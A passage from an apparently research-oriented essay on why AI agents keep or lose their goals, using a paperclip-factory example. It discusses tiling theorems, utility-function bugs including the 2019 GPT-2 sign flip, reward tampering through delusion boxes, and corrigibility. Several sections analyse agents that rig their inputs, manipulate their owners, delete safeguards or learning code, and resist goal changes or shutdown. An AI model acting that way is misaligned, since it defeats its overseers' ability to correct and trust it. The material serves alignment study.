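Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $10. On tails, she pays it $100, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her on heads. Once the coin has come up heads, the agent only loses money by paying, and both causal and evidential decision theorists refuse. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected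 value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. The updateless agent pays, so it never needs to rewrite itself into one that pays.

An agent that chose its whole policy in one calculation would have no later decisions to trust. In the more realistic version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time and is uncertain what it will choose in other situations, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a green or a red button, tells it whether this is the first or second time, and erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is $3 for green and $3.50 for red, so it presses red. An agent in this position has good reason to rewrite itself.

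Demski and colleagues assume that there are no such coordination problems and that the environment doesn't reward or punish rewriting itself. They then prove that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Suppose the clip-making agent buys the risky machine and can hard-wire tonight what tomorrow's agent will do if the machine is faulty. Hard-wiring "swap it" gives a total of 5.5, and hard-wiring "keep it" gives 1. Otherwise, tomorrow's agent will compare the two options itself. If today's agent expects this free choice to be worth at least 5.5, it gains nothing by hard-wiring either response. Today's agent needs to know that tomorrow's agent will follow the usual decision rule, but it doesn't need to know which option the rule will select.

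That expectation is the theorem's main drawback. The agent must value "whatever I choose tomorrow" at least as highly as the best specific option, without knowing which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that it comes close to assuming what the agent wasn't supposed to be able to predict. The theorem also requires that each rewrite change the response to only one situation and trigger no further rewrites. Demski and colleagues expect that future work can relax this restriction considerably, but not completely, because a learning agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

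A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that an agent whose estimate of its future choice is too low by up to ε never prefers a rewrite by more than ε. If today's agent valued tomorrow's free choice at 5.3, it would expect to gain 0.2 from hard-wiring "swap it". Such rewrites stop looking attractive only if the error shrinks to zero for all the available rewrites together as the agent learns, which the theorem does not ensure.

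### Estimating the result of an unfinished calculation

An agent therefore needs sensible estimates of calculations that it hasn't yet done, and ordinary probability theory doesn't provide them. The theory treats logical consequences as already known, including what a given program will output on a given input. Its standard defence is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who broke its laws a set of bets that was sure to lose them money. This assumes that the bookmaker can work out every consequence of what the person believes.

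Logical induction, a weaker standard that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, only requires a reasoner's beliefs to withstand sets of bets that are easy enough to describe and compute. Such a reasoner can assign a probability to the result of an unfinished calculation and reason about its own beliefs without some of the usual paradoxes.

Demski and colleagues want to base a more realistic tiling theorem on this framework, but they list several problems. The reasoner's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to think, so an updateless agent shouldn't let those beliefs determine its commitments. The reasoner also assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence describing its complete state of belief would be too long to be one of them. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification that deals with this length problem. Demski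 and Martín Soto had earlier developed a version of updateless decision theory for such reasoners, but it was not very good, and they did not get a tiling theorem. In 2025, Demski and colleagues could only conjecture that some combination of these ideas would work.

The tiling theorems show that an expected-utility agent can, in principle, trust its later choices without predicting them, but they don't yet apply to an agent that must compute its estimates with limited time and memory.

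### When better code learns worse

Tětek and colleagues proved that an agent with a slightly imprecise search may appoint a successor that does well for weeks and then stays idle forever. A rule like the Gödel machine's would exclude that successor. The successor is worth slightly less than the present program, so no correct proof could show it to be an improvement. But the agent would also have to give up any real improvement that it couldn't prove.

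A series of changes an agent makes to itself can also destroy its ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show this for a learner that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, judged by the evidence so far.

One of their examples, a learner that classifies points by fitting ever more flexible curves, also applies to the factory. Suppose the clip-making agent tries to recognise faulty machines by fitting a polynomial curve to past vibration readings and predicting a fault wherever the curve is above zero. A curve of degree 1 is a straight line and gives a single cut-off. A curve of degree 9 can correctly classify any ten machines with different readings, whichever of them are faulty, so a perfect record on those ten is no evidence that the agent will be right about the eleventh. If the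 agent's utility rewards a good record on past machines, the agent will keep raising the degree.

Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility by the largest number of examples that the available rules can classify in every possible way, which is ten for degree 9. They prove that the learner remains guaranteed to be able to learn from enough examples, whatever their source, if and only if this number has a fixed upper limit across everything the learner could turn itself into. They assume that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging source, and they mostly study one component of the learner at a time. An agent that loses the guarantee may still succeed in a particular factory, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible source of examples.

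The result also depends on the agent being short-sighted. An agent that correctly computed the expected number of paperclips over its whole future wouldn't count a perfect fit to ten machines as an improvement. But a real agent would probably have to use a simpler measure, and past performance is an obvious substitute.

Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard that leaves room for self-improvement. The agent may make a change only if it improves results on a separate set of examples by a fixed margin and keeps the flexibility under a cap that depends on how much data the agent has. The clip-making agent could still change how it fits its curves, and use more complicated curves after it had seen more machines.

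*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a later position paper by the same researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), applies the idea to correction by people. It describes a learner that responds to both its task reward and human feedback, and rewrites itself so that the feedback counts for less and less. The learner still performs well, but correction now has little effect. The researchers illustrate this with a small artificial experiment and don't claim to have found it in deployed systems. A learner can also lose concepts that don't help with its task. If the clip-making agent simplified its world-model by deleting rivers, which never affect its score, and programmers later wanted it to protect the river, the model would contain nothing for their instruction to refer to.

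### No test works for every rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm would let programmers test, for every system, whether the goal would survive each proposed rewrite, even if the system has been certified as safe at present.

Suppose a successor makes paperclips while running another program in the background, and switches to staples if that program ever finishes. To determine whether this successor will make paperclips forever, the test has to determine whether the background program will run forever. A test that could do this for every background program would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property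 and others lack it. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe after the next rewrite.

Some questions remain decidable. An algorithm can check a feature of the code itself, such as whether it has at most 100 states, or the behaviour of one fixed, finite system, though the latter may take impractically long. Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI check the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and raise the same problem. He also argues that any limited test that doesn't reject correct evidence will pass some sequence of rewrites that violates the property. For instance, a forty-day trial would pass the successor that stays idle from the 47th day.

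He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and therefore that no general AI can have one. But his undecidability result concerns a single test that gives the right answer for every possible rewrite, and the clip-making agent doesn't need one. It can choose to consider only rewrites that are easy to check. A successor with no background program doesn't raise the halting problem in this form. The agent's test could also return "don't know", and the agent could then decline the rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that a computer can check, among several ways to contain an AI. He says each of them sacrifices some generality, speed or exactness. How much the agent would lose by declining rewrites it can't verify depends on how many useful ones it could verify, and the theorem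 doesn't settle that.

### Rewrites that come with a proof

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) demonstrates the approach on a programming language that can change its own rules while it runs. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but must supply a proof that it adds to the language without altering existing behaviour. A small checker verifies the proof before the change takes effect.

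One proposed change would let a number act as an instruction to multiply. The expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, would then give 24, while (+ 1 2) would still give 3. The checker accepted this change. It rejected another that would have doubled every numerical result, because no proof could show that existing behaviour stayed the same. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if a checker one level up approves. Amin leaves open which combinations of language and checker can't work together.

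The proof requirement works here because Amin can state exactly what must stay the same. The property "will go on making paperclips" is harder to state exactly, because it depends on the factory as well as the code. The clip-making agent's programmers could still demand proofs of narrower properties, such as that a rewrite leaves the utility function unchanged and that the new search returns the highest-scoring action on its list.

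An agent that refused every unproved rewrite would also refuse sound ones. If the rewrite with the promised 0.9 a day was in fact sound, the agent would be 2.7 worse off for turning it down. Programmers who want the agent to refuse even when the risk of garbling is below 35 percent have to write that refusal into its decision rule, and a paperclip maximiser that expected many more such offers would prefer a successor without the built-in refusal.

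## What a small change to the code does

An agent can decline only the rewrites it evaluates. A programmer's typo, a failing memory chip or a technician can change the utility function without the agent comparing the two versions. From the next calculation on, the program scores everything with the new function, including any proposal to restore the old one. The agent then protects the new goal as reliably as it would have protected the original.

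An agent that protects its utility function therefore preserves whichever goal it has when the protection begins, even if that goal is a mistake. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each night that a memory fault will garble the clip-making agent's utility function, after which the factory will make only 0.05 a day. This risk reduces the value of the agent's future from 6 to about 5.55. Storing three copies of the function and going by the majority would remove the risk, and the agent would give up as much as 0.045 a day to do so. But if the programmers typed "staples" for "paperclips" before the first day, the agent will store three copies of the mistake. It will give up just as much to protect them, and it will guard against the programmers' correction as it would against a memory fault.

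Hibbard proved that his agent never chooses to rewrite itself, but he warns that it may be unable to stop others from corrupting its physical implementation.

### One fault in each part

The effect of a fault depends on where it occurs. Suppose the agent can buy the risky machine (0.55), buy the dependable one (0.6), rearrange the production line (0.9) or leave the factory idle (0). It can also rearrange the line to make staples, which gives no paperclips.

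| Part with the fault | The fault | What the agent does | Paperclip score per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Rearranges the line for paperclips | 0.9 |
| Search | Skips the plan to rearrange the line for paperclips | Buys the dependable machine | 0.6 |
| World-model | Puts the chance of a jam at 50 percent, not 10 | Buys the dependable machine | 0.6 |
| Utility function | Counts staples | Rearranges the line for staples | 0 |
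| Decision rule | Picks the lowest score, not the highest | Leaves the factory idle | 0 |

With the faulty search or world-model, the agent still tries to make paperclips but is worse at it. It has a reason to repair either fault, because both reduce the number of paperclips it makes. With the faulty utility function, the agent predicts and plans as well as before, but now aims to make staples. It has no reason to repair the utility function, because the factory is running very well by its new standard.

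The agent's goal depends on its decision rule as well as its utility function. Picking the action with the lowest expected utility is the same as picking the one with the highest expected value of −*U*, so one wrong comparison sign in the last line of the program reverses the goal even though the utility function is intact. The agent won't fix this error either, because restoring the rule would lead to many paperclips and so has a high expected utility, which the agent now avoids.

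If a misplaced decimal point changes the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.09, the agent turns down a gamble it would otherwise take. With the intended factor, the risky machine with a free swap is worth 7.75 in total and the dependable machine 6. With the mistaken factor, they are worth about 0.63 and 0.66. The agent's utility still depends on paperclips, but those made after today count for very little.

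Faults in an agent's search or world-model can also affect its goal. Tětek and colleagues showed that an imprecise search can lead an agent that rewrites itself to appoint a successor that later abandons the goal. An agent built to make paperclips will make staples if its world-model classifies them as paperclips, until it learns the difference.

Their bounds limit the loss from an error of 0.01 in the utility function to about 0.2, and the loss from an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs to about 1.65. But a small change to the code can change the utility function by far more than 0.01, so the lower bound doesn't mean that a coding mistake there is safer. For example, if someone replaces a day's score *u* with 1 − *u*, the score of an idle day goes from 0 to 1. The error is then 1, and the bound, which is proportional to the error, rises to 20. This is twice the most that any future can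 be worth, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### A deleted term

Leaving something out of a utility function can also have a much larger effect than the size of the edit suggests. Suppose another factory's agent has 100 units of electricity to divide each day between making paperclips, which get *x* units, and cleaning the waste water, which gets *y*. Its utility function is

$$U = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$$

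Because of the square roots, each further unit of electricity adds less than the one before. With 60 units going to paperclips and 40 to cleaning, moving a little electricity from paperclips to cleaning loses about 0.065 per unit and gains about 0.079, so the agent moves it. It stops at 50 units each, where the gain and the loss are equal and the two square roots add up to about 14.1.

Suppose a programmer who is tidying the code deletes √*y*. The program still runs, and the agent is still coherent. It now maximises √*x* alone, so it gives all 100 units of electricity to paperclips and none to cleaning, an allocation worth 10 by the original function. Moving one unit to cleaning would raise √*y* by 1 and lower √*x* by only 0.05, but the agent no longer has any reason to do so.

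Weakening the term does less damage than deleting it. If the programmer had multiplied √*y* by a half, the agent would have divided the electricity 80 to 20, which scores about 13.4 on the original utility function. Even with a weight of one tenth, the agent would have given cleaning about one unit.

The intact agent would refuse to have the term deleted, because it values the resulting division at 10 and the present one at 14.1. The altered agent would refuse to have the term restored, because a successor with the full function would give paperclips only 50 units. The altered agent values that division at about 7.1 and its own at 10. Both agents use the same decision rule and arithmetic.

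In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result. They consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so a little less of one attribute always allows a little more of another. Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

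They add that this outcome isn't necessarily bad. In the factory, it lowers the original total of 14.1 by about 4.1, because even completely untreated water only reduces √*y* to 0. If the function were ln *x* + ln *y*, the agent would still begin with 50 and 50. But with a minimum of 0.01 units for cleaning, deleting ln *y* would reduce the original total from 7.8 to 0, and lower minimums would reduce it further without limit. The second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited losses. Roughly, it must be impossible to make up for an extremely low level of one attribute with more of the others.

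The paper's example is a website that ranks content for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. In the model, total utility rises at first as the ranking gets better at meeting this objective, then levels off and falls below where it started, so a brief test could give a misleadingly good impression. The same happens for every other pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

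### The sign error of 2019

Reversing the sign of a utility function makes the worst outcome the best one. For the clip-making agent, that outcome is an idle factory, which is poor but not frightening. A reversed sign is more dangerous in a system with a detailed model of what people dislike.

Researchers at OpenAI accidentally built a small example, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). They wanted GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text, to write continuations that people liked. In one task, it was to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations at a time, and the researchers used these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give any continuation a score, *r*. They then trained GPT-2 to get higher scores.

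Training on *r* alone tends to produce incoherent text that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original program, so the full reward was

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here π is the probability that the program being trained assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original program assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Such penalties are still common. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists preserving fluency as one reason to use them.

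While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their description makes sense if the first flip reversed all of *R* and the second turned the penalty back:

$$\text{one flip:}\quad -r + \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho} \qquad\qquad \text{both flips:}\quad -r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

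One flip alone would reward the program for low scores and for moving away from natural language. Adding the second flip keeps the reward for low scores but requires the program to write naturally.

The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The program quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training, so they noticed only after it had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented this by letting any of the people rating the text stop the training.

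The incident shows that a system can remain competent when its goal is reversed. It doesn't show a system protecting the reversed goal, because the program only wrote short passages of text and had no opportunity to choose its successor. Its goal also came from people's ratings, not from a function a programmer wrote.

### Whether anyone would notice

A flipped sign would probably rarely do much harm. A system that learns all its skills from its reward would probably learn nothing useful from a reversed one. If it did learn something, it would misbehave early, before it was capable enough to hide the problem, and its builders would switch it off. Most bugs also make a program crash or produce nonsense. The system would produce the worst possible outcome for people only if it had an accurate description of what they value and an effective search, with nothing wrong except the sign.

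These objections are weaker for a hand-coded agent, whose skills do not depend on its utility function. If programmers add the function to a working world-model and search, a reversed sign redirects an already competent system. Sceptics can reply that nobody is likely to build advanced AI this way, and that anyone who did should worry about all the ways to get the goal wrong, not just a flipped sign. Both points seem right, but neither makes the design less fragile.

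The argument that errors are conspicuous is also stronger for a flipped sign than for a deleted term. Deleting √*y* from the factory agent's utility function raises its paperclip score from about 7.1 to 10. A manager who checks only the paperclips will see a 41 percent improvement, and whoever tests the waste water may not find out about the edit for months.

More recently, developers have missed faults in the rewards of trained systems. In a lecture on training AI from human feedback, Lambert summarises OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main signals and made the model sycophantic. The fault was in how the signals were weighted, rather than a flipped sign. The model's benchmark results looked good, and the users who tried it preferred it. Expert testers said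 that it "felt off", but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

Bugs can also survive in published research. *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* reviewed the code behind a paper at a major machine learning conference in 2025. The reviewers argue that serious bugs in the training setup may account for much of the paper's results. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a system an incentive to mislead people.

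### A decoy for sign errors

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considers how to limit the damage from a reversed sign. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose results would be worse than if it quickly killed everyone and filled the universe with paperclips. Suppose *V* is an exact description of everything people value. Reversing one sign in an agent that maximises *V* would make it maximise −*V* and bring about whatever people would hate most. He thinks designers should keep well away from any design that such an error could turn into this kind of agent, even if the error is very unlikely.

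One idea he examines is to add a decoy. The programmers give the agent the utility function

$$U = V + W$$

where *W* makes the worst possible event something harmless and otherwise pointless, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of *U*, the agent covers the universe with these pieces of paper. That is no worse than ordinary paperclips. Someone who wanted to extort something from the agent would also threaten to make the papers, not to hurt people.

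Whether the decoy works depends on which sign flips. Suppose the agent has 100 units of resources. Each unit it spends helping people raises *V* by 1, each unit it spends harming them lowers *V* by 1, and each unit it spends on the papers lowers *W* by 10.

| What the agent maximises | Helping, per unit | Harming, per unit | Papers, per unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* + *W* (as intended) | +1 | −1 | −10 | Helps people |
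| −(*V* + *W*) | −1 | +1 | +10 | Makes papers |
| −*V* + *W* | −1 | +1 | −10 | Harms people |
| *V* − *W* | +1 | −1 | +10 | Makes papers |

The decoy protects against an error that reverses the whole function, such as a wrong comparison sign in the decision rule. It doesn't protect against an error inside *V*, where most of the code would be, or one that reverses the human ratings from which a system learns *V*. The decoy also adds a new way to fail, because if the sign of *W* alone flips, an agent that would otherwise have helped people makes papers.

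Yudkowsky also rejects the simple decoy because the agent would want to remove it. The papers would be very unlikely to exist unless the agent's own code named them. With the numbers above, a reversed agent with the decoy would make papers worth −1,000 by the original *U*, while a reversed agent without it would do harm worth only −100. The intact agent scores both possibilities with *U*, so its own utility function, unusually, gives it a reason to prefer a successor without *W*.

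He suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway in the expected history of the universe and giving it a small enough weight that the agent spends little effort preventing it. The agent then has some reason to keep the decoy *W*, because a successor without it would let the event happen. But an agent that maximised −*V* + *W* would still harm people.

Yudkowsky thinks a deeper solution is to avoid giving an early system a full description of human values, especially of the outcomes people consider worse than death. The system would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. If people labelled examples for it, they could give death and anything worse the same "bad" label, so that reversing the sign would not direct the system toward any particular one of those outcomes. By contrast, OpenAI's reward model had learned from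 raters who were instructed to give one kind of text very low ratings, and training with the sign reversed led the system to produce that kind of text.

He doesn't think the same distance is possible for ordinary catastrophes, since any AI powerful enough to be really useful is close to one that could destroy the world. In those cases, designers have to prevent the error itself, just as calculator makers have to ensure that 17 + 17 gives 34 and not −34.

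### When the function reads the agent's inputs

Even a function with the right terms and signs can refer to the wrong thing. The programmers of the clip-making agent could write its daily score in either of two ways:

```
utility(outcome) = outcome.clips_made / outcome.clips_at_full_capacity
utility(outcome) = outcome.counter_reading / outcome.clips_at_full_capacity
```

As long as the counter works, the two lines give the same scores. But an agent with the second line can reach the maximum total of 10 by locking the counter at full capacity, whereas using the dependable machine without tampering gives 6. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule this out.

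Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs a delusion box. The box stands between the world and the agent's sensors and applies a function *d*, which the agent may choose:

$$o_{\text{received}} = d(o_{\text{sent}})$$

At first, *d* passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents would reprogram *d*. They support their answers with arguments rather than complete proofs.

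An agent that maximises a reward signal sets the box to show the highest reward, which is 1. Suppose it gives probability *P* to the box existing, and would earn an average reward of 0.6 if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least *P*. If it doesn't, it expects at most 0.6*P* + (1 − *P*), even if it gets the full reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is certainly better once *P* is above 1/1.4, or about 71 percent.

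An agent whose goal is to see a particular sequence of observations sets the box to produce the shortest sequence that counts as success. An agent that gets credit for predicting its observations uses the box to make them perfectly predictable. Both cut themselves off from the world, whereas the reward-maximiser can falsify the reward and still let other information through. Only the agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone most of the time, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

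Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-maximiser would behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The box already gives it the highest reward at every step, so it only has to protect the code that keeps the box set that way. In the factory, an agent with a rigged counter would have no reason to make more paperclips, but it would have a strong reason to keep technicians away from its computer.

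### Scoring the world instead of the reading

Hibbard proposed avoiding the delusion box by having the agent calculate utility from its world-model. The agent infers the state of the world from its actions and observations, then scores that inferred state. If it has tampered with the counter, the world-model accounts for the tampering and still estimates the real output.

In one of his examples, a switch keeps each setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next setting. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the remaining one, for an average of 0.875. It could also feed itself false readings, but then it would lose track of the switch and average 0.5, because the score depends on the switch itself.

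In his other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes directly. It must work out that variable from two others that it does observe. At every step the pattern has a 1 percent chance of breaking, so the agent can't learn it once and stop watching. Here too, blocking its own view would lower its score.

These two examples don't prove a result about all such agents. The argument also depends on the agent needing new information. Hibbard notes that in a world without chance events, an agent with a perfect model would place no extra value on further observation, so it would lose this reason to leave its sensors alone. Repairing the clip-making agent means using the first line of code and giving the agent a world-model that can distinguish production from the counter reading.

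A good world-model doesn't help if the score depends on people the agent can influence. An agent that maximises how highly the factory's owner values each day's work could improve the work or make the owner easier to please. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, distinguishes this problem from self-delusion, because the agent would accurately report the owner's changed opinion.

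Hibbard proposes comparing how people would value the same events before and after the agent's action. Suppose a conversation with the agent raises the value its owner would give the coming month from 0.6 to 0.9 a day. The increase comes from a change in the owner, so the agent must value the conversation at 0. In the strictest version, an action gets 0 if it raises people's valuation at any later time. A looser version considers only the average change. The agent learns from past actions which future ones to avoid, and Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will always generalise correctly.

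### When a new world-model replaces the old one

A utility function that scores the contents of a world-model can lose its meaning when the agent changes models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear in the model at all. De Blanc calls the set of things and states in a model its ontology, and uses "ontological crisis" for the problem of finding a meaning for an old goal in a new ontology.

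Suppose the clip-making agent's utility function counts the objects that its world-model labels "paperclip". The agent learns a more accurate model that describes the factory as a distribution of steel with no separate objects. The count is now 0 whatever the agent does, so all its actions tie and it takes the first one on its list. Nobody has edited the utility function, and the agent's predictions have improved. The agent may also never have evaluated the change as a rewrite of its own code, since improving the world-model is part of ordinary learning.

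De Blanc's solution is to translate from the new model to the old. For each state of the new model, a mapping φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state of the old one. The agent can then score a new state *s* by the average score of the old states *s′* to which it may correspond:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find φ, he ignores the names of the states and looks for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that make the two models as interchangeable as possible. Translating a state from one model into the other, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it directly. The two models should also give the same predictions of what the agent will see.

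He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best mapping from ten runs of his program, each with a random starting point, matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and did likewise for the positions next to the ends. It divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

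The translation would be less clear if the goal had been to stand second from the left. The agent would then give the second position in the new corridor a score of 1 and the middle position about 0.5, and it's hard to say whether the programmers would have wanted that. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would take far too much computation for large ones.

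An agent can avoid ontological crises if its utility function refers only to its inputs, because the possible inputs stay the same when the world-model changes. De Blanc mentions this option but finds it unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. For example, a utility function based on the counter's reading rewards the agent for tampering with the counter.

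He suggests that programmers could describe in advance a family of ontologies the agent might adopt, define the utility function on one of them, and have a program translate it to all the others before they switch the agent on. They could then at least inspect the translations and correct them while that was still easy. If the agent has to translate the goal itself later, it will protect whatever translation it arrives at, even a bad one.

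## Why fixes added later tend to be removed

Programmers who aren't sure they wrote the right goal can add safeguards around it. They can limit how long the agent searches, force it to experiment, have it learn a better goal as it goes, or give themselves a button that turns it off. But the agent evaluates a safeguard as it does any other part of its program, by comparing how many paperclips it expects to make with and without it. If the safeguard reduces that number and the utility function doesn't value the safeguard itself, the agent has a reason to remove it.

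### A search that should stop at 100

*Why Reflective Stability is Important*, a short forum post, describes a hypothetical agent whose program contains a loop that runs exactly 100 times, searching through other programs for useful ones. The designers have proved that a search of this length can't find a malicious program able to take over the whole system, and their proof depends on the number 100. If longer searches give better results, the agent may well raise the number, and the proof will no longer apply.

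Suppose the capped search finds a way to make 0.6 a day and a longer one would find a way to make 0.9. Removing the cap tonight is then worth 8.7 and keeping it is worth 6, as with the earlier rewrite that raised output by the same amount. The agent can accept the proof and still remove the cap. If it understands the danger, it includes the risk of a takeover in its calculation, and it would accept a risk of up to about 35 percent if a takeover were as bad as a garbled utility function. The designers wanted no risk at all, but they put that requirement only in the loop and not in the utility function.

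A rule against self-modification may not help, because the clip-making agent could leave its own loop unchanged and write a separate program to run the longer search, just as a satisficer with locked code could build a maximiser. A penalty of more than 2.7 in the utility function for any search beyond 100 steps would give the agent a reason to stay within that limit, but the programmers would have to define "search" well enough to cover every program it might write.

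### Experiments and lessons the agent would skip

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may also remove code that makes it explore. Designers often make an agent try actions that don't look best, so that it can discover mistakes in its world-model. Suppose the programmers force the clip-making agent to rent a risky machine one day in ten. The agent is almost certain that half of these machines are faulty, so it expects to learn almost nothing, and each trial lowers its expected output by 0.05. The expected loss is 0.005 a day, or 0.05 in total, and the agent would delete the rule to avoid it. If nine in ten of the machines now work, the trials would eventually have raised output from 0.6 to 0.91 a day. The agent already seeks out evidence that it expects to be useful. Forced exploration is meant for cases where the agent wrongly expects the evidence to be useless, and that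 same mistake leads it to delete the rule.

Everitt and colleagues have the same worry about a goal that is supposed to improve through learning. Suppose the programmers initially give the agent the goal of making paperclips and add code that rewrites its utility function every night to fit what the owner has said. The agent scores the future by its current function. If it expects the owner to move half of the factory to other products, keeping the learning code is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3 and deleting it is worth 6. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers the related danger that an agent keeps learning but manipulates the process, for example by steering the owner towards asking for paperclips. He reports a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to possible utility functions, but adds that nobody yet knows how to build general agents of this kind.

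### When the programmers want to change the goal

Suppose the programmers realise that paperclips were a mistake and plan to replace the utility function tonight. The new function will lead to only a few stray paperclips, as "return 1" did, so the agent expects 6 if they leave it alone and 1.05 if they go ahead. By its present function, the replacement costs 4.95. If some action costs *c* and lowers the chance of the replacement by *d*, the agent gains by taking it whenever

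$$4.95\,d > c$$

An action that turned a certain replacement into an even chance would be worth up to about 2.5.

The agent has no incentive to avoid the change if it doesn't know about the plan. If it knows but can't affect the plan, *d* is 0, and it makes paperclips until the change. It also accepts the change if every way of avoiding it would sacrifice too many paperclips. Explaining the mistake to the agent wouldn't help, because it may already know that its programmers meant something else, and its utility function counts only paperclips.

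*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with correction despite an incentive to resist it. The agent should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and shouldn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report them, and build only corrigible successors.

One could add a penalty to the utility function for each kind of resistance. Soares and colleagues reject this because an agent that still stands to gain 4.95 has a reason to look for a kind of resistance the penalties don't cover. Even if it never finds one, its builders have made a machine that searches for ways to defeat them. Soares and colleagues would prefer a design without that incentive.

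### A separate score for shutdown

Soares and colleagues make the problem manageable by considering only a shutdown button. They want a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button and gives it no reason to prevent or cause a press. The agent should build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise maximise its normal utility function.

The simplest attempt uses the normal function, *U*<sub>N</sub>, as long as nobody presses the button and a shutdown function, *U*<sub>S</sub>, once somebody does:

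$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

Suppose *U*<sub>S</sub> gives *c* for shutting down and less for anything else. The agent will shut down if it observes a press, but before that it compares *c* with the 6 it expects from a normal future. Suppose also that the chance of a press is 50 percent, and that some action would reduce it to 10 percent but lower the value of a normal future by 0.1. That action is worth 0.9 × 5.9 + 0.1*c*, and doing nothing about the button is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5*c*. The agent therefore tries to prevent the press if *c* is below 5.775. If another action would raise the chance to 90 percent with the same 0.1 reduction, the agent takes that one when *c* is above 6.025. Soares and colleagues prove that there are always such limits on both sides. They consider values of *c* above the upper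 limit potentially very dangerous, since the agent might deliberately do harm to make people press the button.

Setting *c* to 6 avoids both problems for now, but if the agent finds a way to make 0.9 a day, its future will be worth 9, and a *c* of 6 will be far too low.

### Utility indifference

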